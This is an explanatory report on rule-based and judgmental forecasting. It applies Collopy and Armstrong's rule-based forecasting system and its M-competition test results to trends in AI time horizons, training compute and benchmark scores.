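# Rule-based and judgmental methods for forecasting AI capability and compute trends

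## What does it mean to forecast AI progress by rule?

A forecasting rule is an explicit instruction, fixed in advance, that turns data and stated judgments into a forecast. Forecasting AI progress by rule means applying such an instruction to something measurable, such as the computing power used to train the largest models, so that anyone who follows it gets the same answer. Researchers in business and economic forecasting developed the approach long before anyone used it on AI. Their fullest version is rule-based forecasting (RBF), a system of 99 if-then rules that Collopy and Armstrong set out in *Rule-Based Forecasting* (1992) for annual economic and demographic series. Most rules now used for AI are much simpler. The forecaster measures how fast a quantity has been doubling and assumes it will keep doubling at that rate.

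### Three forecasts of one quantity

The nonprofit METR measures the time horizons of AI models, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours, though the model itself does not necessarily work for five hours. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. How long would the longest horizon be at the end of the year?

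The researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. This is a judgmental forecast, one that a person makes without a fixed procedure, though often using data. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the past rate of growth implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she added the rest to allow for signs that growth had recently sped up. She did not use a formula to set the size of that allowance, so someone else with the same chart and the same suspicion could have written 21 or 35. Many experts publish only the number, so readers cannot tell how much of it comes from data and how much from judgment.

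The figure of somewhat less than 20 hours is an extrapolation, a forecast made by continuing a pattern in past values. It depends on choices that a trend line on a chart doesn't show, even though it looks more objective than a guess. The analyst has decided which models to count, in which year to begin the line, and whether to project from the latest measurement or from the trend line's value on that date.

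A written rule settles all this beforehand. An illustrative one, far cruder than Collopy and Armstrong's system, could read:

1. Use METR's published 50% horizons, up to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and nothing later.
2. Start from the latest record, five hours.
3. Take the long-run growth rate (a doubling every seven months) and the recent one (every four months), work out how many doublings each gives by the end of 2026, and average the two numbers.
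4. Publish the result without adjustment.

The rule yields about 29 hours. The long-run rate alone would have given 18 hours and the recent rate alone 48, so the result depends almost entirely on step 3, and a critic can see that immediately. The recent rate was also uncertain. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures, the original report had raised the possibility of a doubling every three to five months, based on six data points.

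The forecast origin is the date after which the forecaster uses no data, here late November 2025. The lead time is the time from the origin to the date being forecast, here 13 months. The no-change forecast, which Collopy and Armstrong call the random walk, serves as a baseline for the others. It predicts that the last value will persist, and so gives five hours. Nobody expects AI to stand still, but a method is useful only if it is more accurate than this baseline.

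### What a written rule buys

Collopy and Armstrong wanted their rules to be "validated, fully disclosed, and understandable". Under one of them, a forecaster who finds the recent pattern in a series suspicious gives more weight to a forecast that repeats the last value with no trend. Forecasters can still disagree about whether a pattern looks suspicious, but the rule settles what to do if it does.

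Anyone with the data can therefore replicate the forecast, or test the same rule on a hundred other series or from twenty earlier dates. A person's guess can't be tested this way, because nobody in 2026 can reliably say what they would have predicted in 2022. Explicit steps also make faults easier to find. While building their system, Collopy and Armstrong removed rules singly or in groups, checked how the forecasts changed, and put the rules back. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is much harder to examine like this. By March 2026 Cotra thought it much too conservative, because METR had already estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Readers can see that the allowance for faster growth was probably too small, but they have no procedure to rerun with a larger one.

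Forecasting by rule still requires judgment. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy (2001), in a later chapter also called *Rule-Based Forecasting*, trace the judgment in their system to two sources, general expertise about forecasting and knowledge of the subject. The analyst exercises this judgment and writes it down before making the forecast.

An explicit rule is not necessarily accurate. "The horizon will double once a year" is a clear rule, but a bad one judging by the record since 2019. The economic evidence on the accuracy of rules is encouraging but limited. *Expert Systems for Forecasting* (Collopy, Adya and Armstrong, 2001) reviewed tests of programs that apply experts' written rules. The programs were more accurate than unaided judgment in six comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in another. Eight comparisons is a small number, and the reviewers had built one such system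 themselves. Armstrong and colleagues report that, under ideal conditions, including a strong trend and a long lead time, that system's errors were one-third smaller than those of a plain average of several extrapolations. Where those conditions were missing, the rules neither improved nor reduced accuracy.

### The AI series

Three kinds of record supply most of the data for AI forecasts.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

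A benchmark score measures a model's performance on a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually as the share it gets right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is an internal measure, but scores on public tests have risen as fast. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) puts the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at about 5% at the start of 2025 and about 25% by that October.

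The remaining kind of measure has no such ceiling. Examples are the time horizon and the capability index, which gives each model a single score, estimated by placing many benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without that ability, the pace is 6 points a year.

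These records behave differently from the annual sales or population figures that economists are used to. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, whereas training compute doubles in a little over five months, or more than twice between annual observations. Percentage scores differ in another way, because they cannot exceed 100%. After doubling from 23% to 46%, a score can double only once more, to 92%. Well before scores reach the limit, a benchmark may saturate, which means that it no longer separates the best models because they solve nearly all of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

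The records are also short. One of Collopy and Armstrong's rules applies only when a series has moved in the same direction for at least six consecutive years, and reasoning models have existed for little more than two. When Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress changed when those models arrived, one of its benchmarks had only about a year of earlier data, too little to give the test much power.

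The way AI capability is measured also changes, whereas General Motors' annual sales, one of Collopy and Armstrong's examples, are reported in dollars every year. METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, going from 170 tasks to 228, and METR (2026) reported that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only five and relied on estimates for the others. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring those capabilities is becoming harder.

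Even when a test stays the same, equal gains on it may not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units that stand for equal amounts of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A rule could therefore forecast time horizons correctly and still mislead a reader who treated hours as units of capability.

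### Doubling times and logarithms

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A seven-month doubling time gives 12/7, or about 1.71, doublings a year, which is growth by a factor of about 3.3. A four-month doubling time gives three doublings a year, a factor of 8. The doubling time in months is 12 times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Fivefold yearly growth is therefore a doubling every 5.2 months, and tenfold growth, the recent rate for time horizons in *METR Time Horizons*, is a doubling every 3.6 months.

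For any other lead time of *t* months, the multiplier is 2^(*t*/*d*). Over 13 months, five hours grows to 18 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and to 48 hours if it is four. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in long-range forecasts. After three years, the starting value has grown 35-fold at the seven-month rate and 512-fold at the four-month rate.

Analysts usually work with the logarithms of such series. A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, o1 about 40 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. On an ordinary chart one metre tall, with 12 hours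 at the top, GPT-4 would sit less than 6 millimetres above the bottom. A line fitted to the raw hours would depend almost entirely on the last two models. In logarithms, the successive steps are 3, 3.3, 2.2 and 2 doublings, so all five models influence the fitted line.

Logarithms also separate the level of a series from its growth. If METR's human timings were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart would be too high but have the same slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found roughly this pattern. A systematic error in the human timings, as large as the spread between individual people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people,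 which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

Epoch AI's index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, so an analyst can fit a straight line to it without transforming it first. Percentages close to their maximum need a curve that levels off.

### Measuring the error

A simple rule can be used to forecast the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast starts in late November 2025, when the last known horizon was five hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, the forecast is 5 × 2^(2.5/7) = 6.4 hours, compared with an actual horizon of about 12 hours.

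- Percentage error is the size of the miss divided by the outcome: (12 − 6.4)/12, or 47%.
- Error in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the outcome over the forecast: 12/6.4 is 1.87, which is 0.91 of a doubling.
- Relative absolute error is the method's error divided by the no-change forecast's error: 5.6 hours over 7 hours, or 0.80. Below 1 is better than no change.

| Forecast for February 2026 | Hours | Percentage error | Error in doublings | Relative absolute error |
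|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.0 | 58% | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 6.4 | 47% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 7.7 | 36% | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Percentage error treats high and low forecasts unequally. A forecast of half the outcome is 50% off and a forecast of twice the outcome is 100% off, though each misses by one doubling. A positive forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% off. On a series that grows by multiples, percentage error therefore favors methods that forecast low growth. Measuring error in doublings removes this bias. Relative absolute error instead adjusts for how hard a series was to predict, so that results from stable and volatile series can be compared.

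Studies that cover many series usually report the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE), the middle value when the percentage errors of a set of forecasts are ranked by size. If five forecasts miss by 5%, 8%, 12%, 30% and 400%, the MdAPE is 12%, while the mean is 91%, mostly because of the 400% miss.

All of these measures require a known outcome, but in AI the outcome is often uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the no-change forecast was nearly perfect and both doubling rules did worse.

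### Fit is not accuracy

METR compared several curves on the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential matched them much better than a straight line in raw hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. This shows that the exponential fits the data used to draw it, but a good fit does not guarantee accuracy on values the forecaster has not seen. For example, a logistic curve rises almost exactly like an exponential at first and then levels off, so it can fit the same points about equally well. METR points out that with only the early part of a logistic curve to go on, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of where it levels off.

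The usual remedy is a backtest, which applies a rule to data up to a past origin and compares its forecasts with what followed. The table of February forecasts is a backtest with only one origin and one outcome, and the four-month rule did best in it. A forecaster could have written that rule down in time, since METR had already mentioned a rate in that range, but an analyst who picks it in December 2026 knows how February turned out. For a backtest to be fair, the analyst has to choose the rule using only what was known at the origin. Collopy and Armstrong used 36 series to adjust their rules, then forecast 90 series without the later values and scored the results.

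Far fewer forecasts about AI can be scored. Sarma and colleagues conclude in a RAND text that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcomes are now known, to check its methods against. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers reviewed it.

Three questions remain for anyone who wants to forecast AI this way. Can forecasters turn what they know into rules that someone else could apply? How should they test those rules with so few outcomes to check them against? And do rules that worked on annual economic data still work on a series that doubles within months, when the benchmark used to measure it may be usable for less than two years?

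## How does rule-based forecasting turn expert judgment into explicit rules?

Collopy and Armstrong needed exact instructions from experts who were used to giving general advice. They sent out a questionnaire, interviewed five forecasting researchers, and then recorded the same five thinking aloud as they worked on real time series. Most of their 99 rules came from the recordings.

### Getting rules out of experts

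*Expert Opinions About Extrapolation and the Mystery of the Overlooked Discontinuities* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1992) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 100 people who had given talks at a 1987 forecasting conference, 49 of whom returned it. On average, 38% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with a proposed guideline. For example, 32% agreed that simple models do better than sophisticated ones on very random series, 24% disagreed and 44% had no opinion.

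The survey was more useful for deciding which features of a series to look at. Of the respondents with an opinion, 92% thought abrupt changes in a series should affect the choice of method. Almost none of the 28 forecasting books in Armstrong's library covered abrupt changes, but 11 of the 99 rules now do. A program also needs instructions for what to do after an abrupt change, and the survey didn't provide any.

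The interviews with five experts (Armstrong himself, Christopher Chatfield, Robert Fildes, Spyros Makridakis and Steven Schnaars) had a similar weakness. One expert recommended relying heavily on the no-change forecast whenever the data showed "high uncertainties or substantial irregularities". That is sensible advice, but a programmer would need to know how large an irregularity has to be and how much weight to give the no-change forecast.

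Experts found such questions easier to answer with a chart in front of them. A pilot study in *Toward computer-aided forecasting systems* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1989) compared interviewing experts with having them think aloud as they forecast, using two experts and six monthly series. In the interview, the first expert recommended a weakened trend or no trend when uncertainty was high. When he later worked on one of the series, he had to decide how much to weaken the trend. He noted that the series had grown exponentially and was still rising, but that it had behaved oddly near the end and stood at the limit of its past range. He gave half the weight to a trend forecast and half to no change. After seeing what had actually happened, he said he had not been nervous enough.

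A session like this yields conditions (odd behavior near the end, a value at the limit of its range) and a number to go with them, whereas the interviews gave no weights. Thinking aloud took about five hours per expert for the session and the write-up, compared with an hour and a half for an interview. It also missed some rules, because the experts reacted only to the series they saw. None of the six series had an upper limit like that of a market share, so the first expert mentioned his rule for such data only in his interview. For the full system, sessions with one of the five experts continued for several months to fill gaps of this kind.

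Some of the experts' instructions were vague. One expert wanted to reduce the trend by a "fair amount" if it had recently been irregular. To turn this into a number, Armstrong and colleagues began with a reduction of 25% a year, tried 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% on 18 series, and moved in whichever direction made the forecasts more accurate. They wanted to stay close to the starting value, and if a weight moved in a direction they had not expected, they undid the change and went back to their reasoning. They also ran a computer search, which found weights that fitted the calibration series better, but these often made little sense or did worse on new series.

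The rules contain a good deal of Collopy and Armstrong's own judgment. The two researchers included a rule only if it made sense to them, and they first checked the system's output against forecasts they had made by eye.

### The four forecasts that the rules combine

RBF combines four well-known extrapolations, using rules to set the weight of each. In the formulas below, *y*ₜ is the latest value, *h* is the lead time in years, and *F* is the forecast.

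**No change.** *F* = *y*ₜ. The level is the last observation and the trend is zero.

**Linear regression** gives the forecast *F* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *h*), where *a* and *b* define the straight line that minimizes the sum of squared errors over the whole history, weighting every year equally. Collopy and Armstrong call the slope *b* the basic trend.

**Holt's exponential smoothing.** This method keeps a running estimate of the level, *L*, and of the trend, *T*, and revises both each year:

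- *L*ₜ = α*y*ₜ + (1 − α)(*L*ₜ₋₁ + *T*ₜ₋₁)
- *T*ₜ = β(*L*ₜ − *L*ₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)*T*ₜ₋₁
- *F* = *L*ₜ + *hT*ₜ

The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values give more weight to recent data. Suppose both are 0.5, last year's level was 100 and the trend was 10 a year. Holt's method then forecasts 110 for this year. If the actual value is 130, the new level is 120, halfway between 110 and 130. The level has risen by 20, so the new trend is 15, halfway between 20 and the old trend of 10, and the forecast for next year is 135. RBF uses the trend from Holt's method as the recent trend.

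**Brown's exponential smoothing.** Here the forecaster smooths the series once, then smooths the result again:

- *S*ₜ = α*y*ₜ + (1 − α)*S*ₜ₋₁
- *D*ₜ = α*S*ₜ + (1 − α)*D*ₜ₋₁
- *F* = (2*S*ₜ − *D*ₜ) + *h* × α/(1 − α) × (*S*ₜ − *D*ₜ)

On a steadily rising series, *S* lags behind the data and *D* lags behind *S* by the same amount. The gap between *S* and *D* therefore shows both how far to raise the level and how steep the trend is.

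This textbook version uses a single constant for both level and trend. The RBF rules set a separate constant for each, and 34 of the 99 rules only set these constants. For example, α for the short-range forecast starts at 0.7, and rule 12 multiplies it by R², the share of the series' variation that the regression line accounts for, so the latest value gets less weight when the series is noisier. For Holt's method, the program picks the constants that best fit the past data.

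### Cleaning the data and coding the series

The first five rules prepare the data. Rule 1 deletes early data from a period when the series worked differently, such as the launch of a product. Rule 2 switches the program to logarithms if growth is multiplicative, meaning it is better described as a percentage than as a fixed amount each year. The other three deal with irregular values.

The analyst then describes the series using 18 features. Most are yes-or-no questions.

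| How the feature is identified | Features |
|---|---|
| Computed by the program (8) | direction of the basic trend; direction of the recent trend; significance of the basic trend; variation about the trend (R²); coefficient of variation; outliers; closeness to a previous extreme; lack of a long recent run in one direction |
| Judged from a chart (6) | irrelevant early data; changing basic trend; unstable recent trend; suspicious pattern; jumps in level; unusual last observation |
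| Judged from knowledge of the subject (4) | causal forces; functional form (multiplicative or additive); cycles; past values in need of adjustment |

Collopy and Armstrong illustrate the coding with General Motors' annual sales up to 1970. They first treated growth as additive, but the forecast began with a drop that did not match the company's history. A multiplicative form matched that history better. They also noticed that the 1970 figure was unusual for the series and concluded, before seeing any later data, that something out of the ordinary must have happened. They then learned that the company had lost 20% of its sales that year because of a strike.

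Two rules apply to such a case. Under rule 3, the analyst adjusts the figure to remove the effect of the strike. Under rule 4, the program replaces the last value with the average of that value and the forecast it would have made a year earlier. As an illustration, if sales were 80 and the forecast from 1969 was 105, the new starting point would be 92.5. Rule 4 made the bigger difference for General Motors. The code "last observation unusual" also triggers several other rules, which reduce the smoothing constants and give the regression line more weight in the trend estimate.

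The example shows how the system works, but it isn't much evidence that the coding is reliable. Anyone who looked at the series around 1990 probably knew that General Motors had recovered from 1970. Rule 4 also applied to only two series in the study, so Collopy and Armstrong had almost no data to calibrate it.

### Causal forces

The most important piece of subject knowledge is the causal force, the net direction in which the factors behind a series push it. An analyst does not need to know how strong each factor is, or even list every factor. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) describes five kinds of force, and a sixth code covers series whose forces the analyst cannot identify.

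| Code | Push if the trend has been up | Push if the trend has been down | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Up | Up | Unit sales of a marketed product |
| Decay | Down | Down | Cost of making a technical product |
| Opposing | Down | Up | Inventories relative to sales |
| Regressing | Toward a mean | Toward a mean | A player's batting average |
| Supporting | Up | Down | Real estate prices, possibly |
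| Unknown | ? | ? | Exchange rates |

Inventories show how opposing forces work. When stocks are high, holding costs lead managers to cut back, and when stocks are low, customers have to wait and managers order more. Supporting forces would keep a trend going in either direction. Armstrong and Collopy point out that ordinary trend methods such as Holt's implicitly assume supporting forces, yet they never found a clear case of them in hundreds of series. The assumption does no harm in many series. For example, if sales are growing and the underlying forces push them up, a method that continues the trend gets the direction right.

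How the forces are coded can greatly change a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues used RBF to forecast the volume of mail sent by members of the US Congress and coded the forces as growth. They then supposed that members had to pay their own postage from 1976 and changed the code to decay, which produced a very different forecast from the same historical data.

A single code fits badly when strong forces push in opposite directions. More driving raised British road deaths, for example, while safety improvements lowered them. The suggested remedy is to forecast traffic and deaths per kilometer separately, coding the first as growth and the second as decay, and then multiply the two forecasts. This can make the result less accurate, because the errors in the two forecasts also multiply.

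### From features to a forecast

The program now builds two models, one for short lead times and one for long. For example, a price cut may dominate next year's car sales, while design and reliability matter more over six years. Both models use the same four methods, but with different weights, and each estimates the current level and the trend.

The short-range model starts by estimating the level with weights of 20% on the last observation, 40% each on Holt's and Brown's estimates, and zero on the regression line. If the last value was higher than the program would have forecast a year earlier, the program raises the level by 15% of the difference if the causal forces also point up, 10% if they point down, and 12.5% if they are unknown.

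For the trend, rule 39 sets starting weights of 0% on no change, 20% on regression, and 40% each on Holt's and Brown's methods. Other rules then adjust these weights according to the features. If the recent trend is unstable, rule 45 adds 20 percentage points to no change and takes them from Holt's and Brown's. If there is a suspicious pattern, rule 46 adds 10 points to no change and takes them from the other three. Because the no-change forecast has a trend of zero, any weight on it makes the combined trend smaller.

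Suppose the regression trend is 10 units a year, Holt's is 20 and Brown's is 25. The rules do not specify how to divide a subtraction between methods, so the table shows equal amounts subtracted from each.

| Stage | No change | Regression | Holt's | Brown's | Combined trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 39, starting weights | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20.0 |
| Rule 45, unstable recent trend | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15.5 |
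| Rule 46, suspicious pattern | 30% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 13.7 |

Two yes-or-no judgments cut the projected growth by almost a third. The long-range model follows the same steps, then adds 15 points to the regression trend unless the basic trend has been changing.

Rules 89 to 95 damp the trend in the long-range model. The program adds up a damping factor, *D*, from these items:

- 5% if the causal forces are unknown (rule 89)
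- 5% if the basic and recent trends point in different directions (rule 90)
- 5% for each of those trends that runs against the causal forces (rule 91)
- (1 − R²)/6 for annual data, or twice that if the long-range trend does not agree with the causal forces (rule 92)
- 5% for a suspicious pattern (rule 93)
- 10% for an unstable recent trend (rule 94)

Rule 95 then multiplies the trend by (1 − *D*)^(*h* − 1), which leaves the first year's trend unchanged and shrinks it further each year after that. For a series with growth forces, an upward trend and an R² of 0.88, rule 92 adds 2% to *D*. If nothing else adds to *D*, the trend in year six is still 90% of its first-year size. If the analyst has also coded an unstable recent trend and a suspicious pattern, *D* is 17% and only 39% of the trend is left by then. The printed rule 95 is unclear about whether the smaller trend applies only to that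 year's growth or to all growth since the forecast origin. The first reading makes more sense, because under the second a heavily damped forecast would rise for a few years and then fall.

The last step is to blend the two models. Under rule 97, the standard case, the long-range model's share is 1 − (100/*B*) × ((1 + *B* − *h*)/100), where *h* is the forecast horizon and *B* is the blending period, six years for annual data. This simplifies to (*h* − 1)/*B*, so the share is 0% in year one, 17% in year two, and 83% in year six. But the comment beside the rule describes a gradual rise to 100% in year six, which would require dividing by *B* − 1. If the short-range model gives 200 for year six and the long-range model gives 170, the forecast is 175 by the formula and 170 by the comment.

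Rules 98 and 99 apply when the short-range and long-range models point in opposite directions. The program then shifts to the long-range model faster than usual if the causal forces match that model's direction, and more slowly if they match the short-range model's.

Like rule 97, rule 23 in the published list has a problem. According to its comment, it is meant for smooth series, but its condition is a coefficient of variation above 0.9, which only an extremely erratic series would have. When Monica Adya and colleagues moved the program to another programming language, they found that ten rules differed between the paper and the code. Adya, Collopy and colleagues (2000), in *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge*, report that six were wrong only in the paper and four only in the code. Only the four errors in the code could have affected the original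 forecasts, and *Corrections to rule-based forecasting* (2000) reports that fixing the errors brought no noticeable gain in accuracy. Adya could find the errors because every rule had been published.

### When the trend runs against the forces

A series is reinforcing if its trends run in the direction of its causal forces, and contrary if they run against them. Causal forces are coded mainly to separate these cases, and they enter into 23 of the 99 rules. The reasoning is that a trend without a cause behind it probably won't last. When both the basic and the recent trend agree with the forces, the program extrapolates them in full or nearly so. When only one agrees, the program relies mainly on that one. When both run against the forces, the program moves the forecast toward no change and damps the trend heavily.

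If the forces are unknown, the program can only compare the two trends with each other. It is more cautious when they disagree.

Armstrong and Collopy later reduced this to one instruction that works with any extrapolation method: do not extrapolate a trend that opposes the causal forces. The 1992 rules are much milder. If the regression, Holt's and Brown's trends are identical and the forces oppose them, rule 41 shifts 15 percentage points of weight to the no-change forecast, so the short-range model still projects 85% of the trend. In the long-range model, damping then gradually reduces the trend further.

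Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bet between the economist Julian Simon and the ecologist Paul Ehrlich. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that the price of any natural resource, adjusted for inflation, would not rise by any future date. Ehrlich accepted, and chose ten years and five metals whose prices had recently been rising: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Over the long run, metal prices had fallen. Armstrong and colleagues code the forces as decay, because mining methods improve, transport becomes cheaper and manufacturers find substitutes. The basic trend therefore agreed with the forces, but the recent trend was contrary to them.

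Holt's method, which follows the recent trend, forecast sharply higher prices for all five metals. RBF forecast a rise at first, because a short-term trend may continue for a while, but over the ten years the long-term decline outweighed the recent trend in its forecast. All five prices fell, so Simon won the bet.

The authors made these forecasts after the bet was over, so they knew who had won when they chose how to code the forces. Someone in 1980 who expected growing demand to exhaust the best ores could have coded the forces as growth. The forces would then have reinforced the recent trend, and the same rules would have given more support to Ehrlich's side. Such rules make it easier to see where forecasters disagree about metal prices, but the forecaster still has to decide which view of the causes is right.

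### Where judgment remains

Collopy and Armstrong each coded 36 series independently to see whether two people would code a series the same way. On average, they agreed on 89% of the codes. They agreed on 81% of the codes for causal forces, 81% for a changing basic trend, and 75% for functional form.

These figures are less impressive after accounting for chance. About 83% of the series in the study had a multiplicative form, so two coders who assigned that label at random 83% of the time would agree on 72% of series. The observed 75% is barely higher. Agreement on causal forces is more meaningful, because random coders would agree only about half the time if they coded 68% of series as growth and most of the rest as unknown.

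The two coders, Collopy and Armstrong, had also designed the system. They acknowledge that their shared experience may have helped them agree, and that they had not shown others could replicate the coding. They had little information to work with, since some series had titles as vague as "Company Data". Specialists in a field might agree more often, or they might agree less because they have stronger opinions.

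Some features have precise definitions. For example, a value is near a previous extreme if, after the trend is removed, it is above 90% of the past maximum or below 110% of the past minimum. Other definitions are looser. A suspicious pattern is "a substantial change in the recent pattern", and an unstable recent trend is one with "marked changes". These two features are hard to tell apart but affect the forecast differently, and an analyst who marks both for the same fluctuation reduces the trend twice.

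Later work replaced some of this judgment with simple statistics. Adya, Collopy and colleagues (2001), in *Automatic Identification of Time Series Features for Rule-Based Forecasting*, automated the coding of six features, including functional form and unstable recent trends. The program found these features more often than people did, but across 122 series the forecasts were about as accurate as before. The six did not include suspicious patterns or causal forces. Armstrong and colleagues see little need to automate causal forces, because an expert can code them in less than a minute per series.

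The weights are judgments too, although they look like measurements. Rule 89 originally damped the trend by 5% when the causal forces were unknown. Many series in a later forecasting competition had labels no more informative than "Sales", so Adya and colleagues treated the forces as unknown throughout and recalibrated the rule. They found that 40% worked best for annual data. With no other damping, the original rule leaves 77% of the trend in year six, and the new one leaves 8%.

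## How was rule-based forecasting tested, and how accurate was it?

Collopy and Armstrong tested their rules on data from the M-competition, a forecasting contest organized by Spyros Makridakis. According to *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, the contest, whose results appeared in 1982, compared 21 methods, generally on 1,001 economic series. All 21 methods extrapolated from past values alone, because the organizers had no data on causes. Using the contest's data let Collopy and Armstrong compare their system with standard methods on the same series.

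### The 1992 test

Collopy and Armstrong used 126 annual series, about 70% of those in the contest, covering companies, industries, national economies and populations. The series had between 15 and 58 observations, with a median of 21. They withheld the last six years of each series and forecast them from a single origin, producing one forecast per series for each lead time from one to six years.

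They tuned the rules on 36 series and forecast 18 new ones, the first validation set (V1). Next they added those 18 to the tuning set, revised the rules and forecast 36 more series (V2). They then added those 36, bringing the tuning set to 90 series, revised the rules again and forecast the last 36 (V3).

The main comparison was with equal-weights combining, a plain average of six extrapolations, which earlier studies had found hard to beat. The table also includes the no-change forecast and the "typical method", the middle result among nine methods from the contest. The figures are MdAPEs in percent, as Armstrong and colleagues report them. The rows for all 90 series show the average of the three medians, weighted by the number of series.

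| Lead time and series | No change | Typical method | Equal weights | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, V1 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 1 year, V2 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 year, V3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 year, all 90 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 years, V1 | 30.1 | 23.3 | 22.8 | 13.0 |
| 6 years, V2 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 9.1 |
| 6 years, V3 | 25.2 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 14.2 |
| 6 years, all 90 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 11.9 |

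One year ahead, rule-based forecasting (RBF) had an error of 3.0%, compared with 3.5% for equal weights. Six years ahead, its error was 11.9%, compared with 20.7%, a reduction of 42%. Collopy and Armstrong compared the two methods on each of three validation sets at one year, at six years and over all six years together. RBF was more accurate in all nine comparisons, significantly so in five. When the three sets were pooled, RBF was significantly more accurate at one year, at six years and over all six years.

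The averages combine results from three versions of the rules, because Collopy and Armstrong wanted to evaluate the process of making rules more than any particular set. The results show that they could revise their rules repeatedly and still forecast new series well. There is less evidence for the 99 rules they published, which are the third version and were tested only on the 36 series of V3. On those series, their six-year error was 23% lower than for equal weights, about half the reduction in the combined averages.

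The equal-weights average was also a weak benchmark for six-year forecasts, where it did worse than the typical method. Two of the six extrapolation methods in the average, simple exponential smoothing and an adaptive version of it, always forecast a flat line, although 83% of the series had significant trends. Some of RBF's advantage may therefore come from combining better-suited methods rather than from the rules that weight them. RBF's six-year error was 37% lower than the typical method's.

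In V3, rule-based forecasting was more accurate than the equal-weights forecast on 61% of the series. But its mean percentage error was higher, which suggests that a few of its errors were very large.

### Where the advantage lay

Collopy and Armstrong had predicted that RBF would do best on series with clear trends, little noise, stable patterns and known causal forces. To test this, they ran the final rules on all 126 series. For each series, they divided RBF's total error over six years by the total error of the no-change forecast. The table gives the median of this relative error. Instability features include outliers, jumps in level and changing trends.

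| Condition | Series | Equal weights | RBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forces known | 104 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Causal forces unknown | 22 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| No instability features | 19 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| One | 39 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Two | 48 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| More than two | 20 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Significant long-term trend | 104 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| No significant trend | 22 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Little variation about the trend | 100 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
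| Much variation | 26 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

On the most stable series, RBF's error was about half that of the equal-weights average. On series with at least two instability features, which were more than half of the total, the two methods were about equally accurate. These figures are probably somewhat too favorable to RBF, because Collopy and Armstrong had already tuned the rules on 90 of the 126 series.

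Armstrong and colleagues report that, on the 104 series with known causal forces, coding those forces reduced the MdAPE by a little over 4% one year ahead and by 12% six years ahead. These gains are useful but much smaller than RBF's 42% advantage over equal weights, so most of that advantage probably had other sources.

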